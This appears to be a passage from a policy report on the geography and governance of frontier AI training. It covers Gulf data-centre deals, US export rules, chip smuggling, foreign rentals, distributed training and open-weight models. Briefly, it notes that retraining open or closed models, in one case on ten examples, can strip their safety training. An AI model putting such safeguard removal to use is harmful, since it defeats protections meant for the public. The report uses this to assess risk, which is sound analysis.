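Skilled people are more widely spread than chips or money, at least by nationality. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. Their sample was the 100 most-cited people who used the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025.

The 87 include anyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States or China. A Canadian who has spent twenty years at a company in San Francisco counts, and so does an American who teaches in London, so the figure doesn't show how many of the 87 work at American companies. Citations also build up over decades and favor people who publish, while much of the knowledge of how to run a 100,000-chip cluster stays inside the companies that own or rent one.

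Stanford HAI reports about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors working in the United States in 2025, compared with 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in Britain. These figures leave out China, and they include many people who have never worked on a frontier model.

Abecassis and colleagues think other countries could "call home" many of the best researchers by offering high salaries, enough compute and an attractive project. They give no evidence of how many would accept, and a researcher who wants to train the largest models has strong reasons to stay where the chips are. But the American advantage may be weakening. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year.

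A country can't halt a training run by asking its citizens abroad to come home, and most democracies couldn't order them to. The country where they work has more influence. It can refuse them visas, and the June order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models. Losing specialists would slow a developer down, perhaps badly, and could make it less safe if those who left were the ones doing the safety tests.

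### Blocking a run and causing harm

At least six states could block or delay some frontier training: the United States, China, Malaysia, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Carelessness in the first three could harm other countries, because American and Chinese developers could lose control of a model and poor security at Malaysia's Nusajaya site could let someone steal one. Carelessness at a Taiwanese chip factory, by contrast, would mostly result in defective chips.

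Another state with a careless developer adds a link to weakest-link risk, while a state that can only withhold parts adds a possible check on the existing links. No state in the table can block every run. Taiwan, for example, has little leverage over a Chinese cluster that uses Huawei's chips. The last column counts only direct harm, so it excludes the danger a supplier contributes to by selling to a reckless developer, since the developer still has to make the mistake.

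| Layer | Main organizations | States that could block or delay training | What they could do | States where carelessness could directly harm others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 American, at least 8 Chinese | 2: United States, China | Stop a run | 2: United States, China |
| Chip owners and operators | 5 American companies own 71% of compute | 2: United States, China | Stop a run on machines their companies control | 2: United States, China (through poor security) |
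| Known sites of at least 250,000 H100-equivalents | Several | 2: United States, Malaysia | Stop a run on their soil | 2: United States, Malaysia (through poor security) |
| Chip design | 5 | 2: United States, China | Slow a run, delay the next | 0 |
| Chip fabrication | 1 outside China | 1: Taiwan | Delay the next run | 0 |
| Advanced memory | 3 | 2: South Korea, United States | Delay the next run | 0 |
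| Most advanced lithography | 1 | 1: Netherlands | Delay runs some years away | 0 |
| Capital | Many | Mainly the United States | Delay the next data center | 0 |
| Researchers | Many | Mainly the United States, outside China | Slow a developer | 0, apart from their work for developers |

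## The Gulf states as new hosts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are trying to attract American AI companies with cheap energy, rich state investment funds and rulers who can approve a huge project quickly. Neither country has a frontier developer or makes leading AI chips, and both need Washington's permission to import the chips. The UAE's campus near Abu Dhabi is a good test of whether a new host country adds a new decision-maker, because many of its terms are public.

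### The plan for Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the data center campus on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity. That capacity is about six times what OpenAI's computers at Abilene can draw today. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build and run the campus with American partners. The announcement reserved the computers for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised tighter checks on customers.

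The first gigawatt is a cluster called Stargate UAE. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts its cost at $30 billion and lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank among the partners. It was less clear who would use the other four gigawatts. In September 2025, G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but had not signed a deal with any of them, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

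The roles of host, builder and financier, which are separate at Abilene, overlap in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 and a state investment fund set up MGX, an AI investment firm that helped found the Stargate project in the United States. G42 and MGX also own Khazna, the company building the campus (Alexander 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). Khazna, OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi, is therefore linked to both the host government and an investor in OpenAI's American data centers. These links give the UAE unusual influence over OpenAI, but also a financial reason not to harm it.

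Reuters reports that the UAE agreed, in return for the chips, to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites. The investment is fairly easy to verify, but the promise about China is harder because a Chinese developer could rent G42's Nvidia chips through a company registered elsewhere, even if G42 removed every Chinese machine from its buildings.

### From licenses to a list of approved buyers

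The United States took more than a year to decide which companies could have advanced chips in the UAE. In May 2025 the two governments were discussing up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year through 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025), which relied on a Bloomberg report. That October the United States approved exports only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to reciprocal investments, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

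G42 had to wait until November 2025, when the Commerce Department let it and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Bloomberg Government, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025). If each chip matches about 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B300 does, each company could buy about 88,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI needed roughly 250,000 for GPT-6 Astra, but a single cluster of 88,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 54 days.

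G42 removed Huawei equipment to win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. After talks in March, the US State Department tied further chip exports to "demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged G42's progress on what the company calls its Regulated Technology Environment, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

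In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients. The table is based on the text of the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Time limit on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the military | No | None stated |
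| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | None stated |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No | Expires April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | Yes, but the department intends to review applications favorably | – |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless the department adds them to the list | – |

G42 and Core42 must apply again if they have not become American companies by the April deadline. In September 2026, G42's executives held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. Government agencies face no such deadline, and the list of approved recipients sets no chip limit for any recipient.

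The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises exporters to check every user, not just the purchaser. A rule about who receives chips may still miss a customer who rents them from abroad. The Commerce Department addressed that problem in November with a second rule, which requires a license for chips in any data center that supplies "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The July exemptions don't override restrictions on how buyers use the chips, so the November rule should apply to G42 as well.

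### What exists in December 2026

On December 8, 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test a facility before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Crews were also preparing for the next phase. Khazna was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in the emirate of Ajman, as Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

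The UAE has therefore completed buildings for 4 percent of the announced 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI had found no computers operating at the campus three weeks earlier. It estimates that the first-phase buildings should hold 253,000 H100-equivalents once the chips are installed and running.

The remaining 96 percent needs a lot of electricity as well as chips. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

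The gap between planned and installed computing capacity is wider in Saudi Arabia. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. The company plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its individual projects are much smaller.

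In September 2026 Humain and its partner DataVolt began building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In October Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a site in Riyadh (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). That month it also agreed with Nvidia on up to 84 megawatts of new capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Humain expects the 84 megawatts to power about 27,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026).

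| Project | Country | Announced size | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | UAE | 5,000 MW | Buildings for 200 MW finished, testing under way |
| Ajman | UAE | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Oxagon | Saudi Arabia | 1,500 MW | First 100 MW under construction |
| Riyadh (Al-Saad) | Saudi Arabia | 100 MW, with an option for 200 | Seeking a contractor |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Saudi Arabia | Up to 84 MW | First chips planned for the end of 2026, more in 2027 |
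| Amazon's AI region | Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 MW | Planned by 2028 |

These figures may overlap, because the chips from the Nvidia deal have to go into some building. None of them measures running computers. Microsoft also planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026. Epoch AI's data from that month show no operating site in either country with 40,000 or more H100-equivalents.

On November 8, Humain signed for loans of up to $667 million from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Up to $293 million will pay for GPUs that use about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million will pay for grid connections big enough for a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The connections could therefore supply about 40 times as much power as those GPUs use. At the number of GPUs per megawatt in the Nvidia deal, 25 megawatts would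 supply about 8,000 GPUs.

Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, was the first customer to sign up for Humain's Red Sea campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). But Humain still has to ask Washington for licenses, because Saudi Arabia didn't get the treatment that the UAE got in July.

### Training or inference

Most of the partners' statements about the Abu Dhabi campus suggest that it will be used for inference rather than training. The Commerce Department's announcement promised quick responses for the nearly half of the world's people who live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, but distance from users hardly matters in training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE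 Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the country. Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on using its models in government and the energy industry.

Frontier training in the Gulf before December 2026 is very unlikely, because anywhere but the unfinished campus, it would have required a site several times larger than those Epoch AI had found there. Alexander cites an industry count of about 1 gigawatt of data centers built or under construction across the Gulf at the end of 2024, most of them for ordinary cloud computing.

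That could change within months, since the same chips can both train models and serve them to customers. The first phase at Abu Dhabi will have about as much capacity as OpenAI needed for Astra, and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than three weeks. The site might also do only part of a run. For example, OpenAI could use it mostly to serve customers, but also to do some of the reinforcement learning for a model pre-trained in Texas. The UAE would then host frontier training in a limited sense, which counting data centers would not reveal.

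Gulf institutes have trained their own models for several years. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments). By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4% of 10^26. The institute rented the chips from Amazon at a time when the UAE's own cloud regions had no suitable ones and the country could not yet host much training.

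Humain has inherited ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that a Saudi government agency developed, and G42 has also trained language models. Their models appear well behind the leading ones. No Gulf country appears in Stanford HAI's count of notable models from 2025, although that count depends partly on popularity and influence, so it doesn't directly measure ability.

### Missiles and mountains

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that satellite images in July showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them.

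In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It included a map of the site's supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them said the later phases would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with extra protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters couldn't establish how close the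 government was to a decision.

Dispersing the campus would suit inference better than training, because training is harder to spread over several sites. But the UAE might not lose much, because if one site in the new network had a gigawatt of capacity, it would be larger than OpenAI's Abilene campus is today.

Dispersal protects against missiles but also raises the risk of theft, because each site that answers requests with a model needs a copy of its weights. As an invented example, suppose a developer keeps copies at ten sites, each with a 0.5 percent yearly risk of theft, and adds one in the Gulf with a 1 percent risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 4.9 to 5.8 percent. If the developer uses three Gulf sites instead of one, each as hard to guard as the first, the chance rises to 7.7 percent. Using more sites raises the risk unless the smaller sites are much more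 secure, as a bunker inside a mountain might be.

An air strike on a data center is unlikely to release a dangerous model. It destroys machines and interrupts services, which is serious for the owner, but the failure does not spread to other countries. The indirect risks seem more important. Guards and engineers may leave during an attack, and staff may rush to copy weights to a site with weaker protection. There is no public evidence that either happened at the Amazon sites.

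The war has also made it less certain that the remaining gigawatts will be built. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand, but Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers.

### The argument over the deals

The US government justifies the July rule mostly on defense and trade grounds, citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, worth over $1 trillion. It also credits the country with a working system of export controls and notes that an American export control officer works there. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, argues that the rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The AI industry also needs Gulf money. MGX raised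 $49 billion for AI investments in July, and state-backed funds from the region are among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

The concessions so far support part of this case. By making access to American chips conditional, Washington got G42 to remove Huawei's equipment from its buildings and accept monitoring to American specifications. The threat of exclusion similarly made careless players improve in the Maastricht experiments. The UAE also had no good alternative supplier, since Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's.

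Critics doubt that the safeguards will hold. When the first agreement was being discussed, John Moolenaar, the leading Republican on the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails". It was then unclear whether Chinese developers could train models on American chips in the UAE, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). The November 2026 rule partly addresses that concern, but its effect depends on how the department interprets "significant" and whether it can identify the real customer.

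The July rule brought new objections. Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in the rule's new export group outside the multilateral export control regimes. A former Commerce Department official told her that officials would no longer have room to debate sales to companies like G42. Washington had used those debates to get its concessions. The April 2027 deadline gives it leverage over G42, but it now has less leverage over the Emirati government.

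Senator Elizabeth Warren objects to the Trump family's business ties with the UAE, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 percent of the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. A report by the minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee dates the half-billion-dollar investment to four days before the inauguration and counts at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. MGX also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The sequence doesn't prove that the investment led to the decisions, and the government had other reasons to reward an ally in wartime. But if private interests do influence the terms, the United States is less reliable at enforcing them.

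Almost all of this argument is about China and corruption. A Gulf developer could keep every chip away from Chinese customers, pass every American inspection, and still test its models badly. The July rule restricts who may receive and use the chips, but it sets no safety standard for models trained on them.

### Who decides how carefully a model is trained

The Gulf's effect on weakest-link risk depends partly on who controls the training. The Gulf might add a link if local bodies decide how to train frontier models, or extend an existing one if American developers keep making those decisions under American terms. In both cases, it adds a place that somebody could attack, seize or rob.

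The first phase at Abu Dhabi seems to extend existing links rather than add a new one. OpenAI is the only frontier developer with an announced cluster there, and its staff in San Francisco would presumably choose the tests and decide when to stop a run. The US government could give orders to OpenAI and Oracle, as it did to Anthropic in June. Moving a training run there from Texas would therefore change the risk mainly through differences in site security, while an extra run would add its own risk.

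The case for a new link depends on what G42 and the Emirati government do with their own chips. G42's share of the first phase, reported in 2025 as a fifth, would be about 51,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three months. They also don't have to train from scratch. In July G42 joined an alliance started by Nvidia, and Xiao said, "Frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A company in the UAE can download such a model, train it further with far less compute than its developer used, and decide for itself whether to make it safer or remove its safeguards.

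Selling a majority of G42 to Americans would give the US government a stronger legal claim over the company, but the same executives might keep running its models from Abu Dhabi. The following facts would be more informative than its shareholders' nationality.

| What to find out | American developer still decides | Local body decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start and stop a training run | The developer's own staff | G42, Humain or a ministry |
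| Who holds the weights | The developer alone, in encrypted form | A local organization has a copy it can retrain |
| Who sets the safeguards | The developer applies the same rules as at home | The host can demand weaker ones by law or contract |
| What happens in a dispute | The American operator can shut the machines down remotely | The host can keep them running |
| What G42 must do to keep its chips after April 2027 | Meet conditions that cover training as well as exports | Meet conditions on exports only, or none |

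If the Emirati military received a copy of OpenAI's best model and permission to retrain it, there would be a new decision-maker, even if OpenAI ran every other machine on the campus. Saudi Arabia is further from that outcome because Humain has less hardware and still needs licenses. But Humain owns a model and plans to own its data centers, so it could become a separate developer if it got enough chips and specialists.

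The UAE could seize the campus whoever trains there, though it has strong reasons not to, because it depends on American military help and has promised large investments in the United States. But Alexander warns that relying on a few officials and royals can lead to sudden changes of policy in the Gulf, and the alliance could end while the data center is still usable. An American export ban would work too slowly, because a government that seized the first phase intact, with people who knew how to run it, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP before the lack of spare parts mattered much. Giving the operator a way to disable the machines remotely would be a better safeguard.

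Theft is the most immediate of these risks, because weights can be stolen even if no models are trained in the Gulf. OpenAI will have to store weights in Abu Dhabi once it serves customers from there, and the outside review reported in December 2026 found that OpenAI's defenses wouldn't stop skilled government hackers even in the United States. The UAE's promises about China don't bind Iran or any other state that might try to steal the weights. OpenAI could reduce the danger by keeping its most capable models in the United States and serving the Gulf with older or smaller ones, but its hosts would then get less advanced models than they expected.

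## How training could spread beyond the present hosts

The Gulf campuses can grow only as fast as the US government approves chip exports to them. Training could also spread with less American permission or none. Chinese developers have obtained restricted chips or rented them abroad, better methods make each training run cheaper, and other governments may decide to pay for a frontier developer of their own. Some of these changes would add a decision-maker, while others would only give an existing one another place to train.

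### Diverted chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China in violation of these rules by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. About three times as much of this compute probably arrived in 2025 as in 2024.

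The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips and specified that $510 million worth of them had reached China. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia had counted in its data centers.

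Epoch AI guesses that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If half of the alleged 300,000 chips reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

As a check, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one seems to handle. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000. But both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk drew on the same older estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. China's total compute is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about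 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that was the total at the end of 2025, the median estimate of smuggled chips would be less than a quarter of it.

The 660,000 H100-equivalents would be more than enough to train a model like GPT-6 Astra if they were in one place, but they are divided among many buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six years on 2,000 H100s working at a quarter of their peak speed. If the Supermicro allegations are true, some buyers must have far more chips than that. Still, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling can supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the largest American cloud companies.

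Smuggling mostly helps existing developers, which already decide for themselves how careful to be. It lets them do more and larger training runs, but it doesn't add a host country and seldom adds a decision-maker. It does weaken a check on existing developers. Washington got G42 to accept monitoring in return for chips, but it can't demand anything from a buyer it doesn't know about. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so any conditions on their use would have to come from Beijing.

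### Renting computers abroad

Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest models in data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report that TechSpot summarizes. They moved more of this work abroad after the United States tightened its controls in April 2025.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that computers rented abroad provide 23 percent of China's compute in 2026 and could provide 32 percent by 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two-thirds of the demand for these rentals goes to Southeast Asia. There are no public data on how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of capacity across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked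 to China, based on known owners and tenants, or 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

In Malaysia the share is above 45 percent. DayOne is one of the region's two largest operators with Chinese ties, and Garcia Herrero connects it to China mainly through ByteDance. Malaysia ranks second among the known hosts because of DayOne's site at Nusajaya. It may therefore rank that high largely because Chinese developers needed somewhere to train, although Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at the site.

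Until November 2026, American law generally allowed such rentals. Exporters had needed a license since 2023 to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, announced a rule to close that gap.

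The rule, which also applies to G42, took effect on November 19 and covers customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It requires a license for compute above a "significant" threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. That many chips would take about 17 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers far more than frontier training.

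Data centers that already served such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions." The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The US government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in those countries, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

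Nvidia soon told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If release speed is proportional to compute, Moonshot would be losing about half its compute, which means it depends on foreign computers much more than the average Chinese user does. But a complete cutoff is not certain. The Commerce Department can grant licenses, and Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks between the two governments before their trade truce ends on January 10.

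When a Chinese developer trains a model in a rented data center in Malaysia, its staff still choose the safeguards, so training spreads to another country without adding a new decision-maker. But the move gives more governments influence over the training. Malaysia can inspect the data center, and the United States can pressure the operator by threatening its chip supply. Both lose that influence if the developer moves the work back to China.

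*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) similarly argues that AI restrictions in general, without a supervised alternative, lead users to move to places where outsiders can see less. This is a weaker objection to the November rule because there is no public sign that Malaysia or the United States was checking how carefully Chinese developers trained their models. Washington could even learn more under the rule, because data centers must now identify their customers in China and several other countries. As it stands, the rule reduces the risk only by reducing the number or size of training runs. It gives no developer a reason to be more careful, and a developer that falls behind may take more risks to catch up, as weak teams do in the race model.

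### Training across distant sites

If a developer could train a frontier model across many small sites, it wouldn't need a huge data center, and governments could no longer find frontier training by looking for large buildings. The main obstacle is pooling gradients across the sites, which takes ten minutes over a household connection for a model with 600 million parameters. For a model with two trillion parameters, each site would need about 200 gigabits per second to finish in the same time, and 6,000 gigabits per second to finish within Meta's ordinary training step of 20 seconds.

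Large companies can lease or build fiber that fast, but everyone else has to pool their changes less often. For example, each site can train its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites average their changes and continue from a common version. That cuts the traffic to a hundredth, or about 60 gigabits per second in this case, and compression can reduce it further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model usually learns less from the same amount of compute.

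Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with two trillion parameters needs 32 terabytes, the combined memory of 400 H100s. Developers can divide a copy among several sites, but then those sites have to exchange data much more often.

Public runs of this kind are still small. In May 2025 the American company Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open-weight model on computers around the world. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers called it the largest run of its type at the time. At six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half a percent of 10^26.

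The gap to the frontier is wider than that. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for 90 days on 250,000 H100-equivalents at a quarter of their peak speed, it used about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Frontier training compute has grown four to five times a year over the past decade, according to Kumar and Manning, so a thousandfold gap is a lag of four to five years.

A company that links its own distant data centers adds places where somebody could steal the model, but the same staff still decide how to train it. The November rule already counts linked data centers as one when totaling Chinese customers' compute use. An open run like Covenant-72B is harder to govern. Participants could join and leave during training, so no host could have stopped it by closing one building. The organizers of such a run are new decision-makers, and their home governments may be the only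 governments with much influence over them.

Governments could use the same methods to combine their national computers. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, describes work on this by the French supercomputing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol. They use federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. That would help countries that don't want to send each other sensitive records, but it doesn't remove the limits on speed. Abecassis and colleagues, who want such countries to build a frontier model together, still expect concentrated compute to perform somewhat better.

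### Falling costs and copied models

Matching any given model gets cheaper every year. Gomes cites Stanford HAI's finding that hardware costs have fallen by about 30 percent annually. Better training methods have saved even more. Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Together these trends cut the cost of matching a fixed model by about three quarters each year. The much bigger savings people often quote, such as a 280-fold fall in under two years for answers as good as GPT-3.5's, are in the price of inference, not training.

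Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on its final training run, this year and every year after. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run of 2026 will cost about $1.15 billion, and that this cost will grow by a factor of 2.4 each year. The table extends their projection to 2029.

| Year | Cost of that year's leading run | Cost of matching the leading model of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
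| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $1.15 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $285 million |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $70 million |
| 2029 | $15.9 billion | $17 million |

The developer can match the 2026 model after about a year and nine months. By then the leading run costs about $5.3 billion, and the developer's fixed budget covers less than a fiftieth of that cost, down from a twelfth in 2026. The leading developers benefit from the same cheaper hardware and better methods. Each year their dollars go four times as far and they spend 2.4 times as much, so their models improve as if their compute had grown almost tenfold. The developer with the fixed budget starts about 13 months behind them and is about 27 months behind three years later.

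These cost estimates are rough. Anthropic's chief executive predicted runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If today's leading run costs $5 billion, the developer needs 2.8 years instead of 1.75 to match it. If hardware keeps getting cheaper but methods stop improving, matching even the $1.15 billion run takes almost seven years.

A developer two years behind the frontier may still be dangerous unless defenses have improved by then, and many more organizations will be able to afford to train models at that level. Kumar and Manning forecast rapid growth in the number of models above a fixed compute threshold. Because their forecast considers only compute, the number of models that reach a given level of ability should grow even faster. Falling costs therefore probably add more decision-makers than smuggling and foreign rentals do, and these decision-makers can appear in countries that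 have no large data center.

Open-weight models spare a newcomer most of this expense. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the best open models were about three months behind closed ones in some abilities and more than six months behind overall. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards. Gomes objects that closed models have the same weakness if customers can retrain them, citing an experiment in which retraining on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, undid the safety training of one of OpenAI's models. But companies can monitor customers who retrain closed models and close their accounts, while they can't recall an open model once someone has downloaded it.

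Anyone who retrains an open model decides what safeguards it has. Most of them can't make it much more capable, so how much harm they could do depends largely on what the original developer chooses to release. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to press developers to stop releasing weights once the models could serve as weapons, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. Gomes would rather keep models open and build controls into the chips that run them, but this would take years to work because the chips already in use lack them.

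A developer can also learn from a closed model without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have made this harder. According to a source in The Business Times, Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these defenses. It instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size. If that is right, better design made up for some of what Z.AI lost.

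Distillation gives a follower some of the leader's abilities, but the follower still chooses its own tests and safeguards. It therefore rarely adds to the number of decision-makers, but it can help an existing one reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Unlike cheaper hardware, distillation depends on access to the leader's model, so American companies can slow it without waiting for a government to act.

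### A shared developer for middle powers

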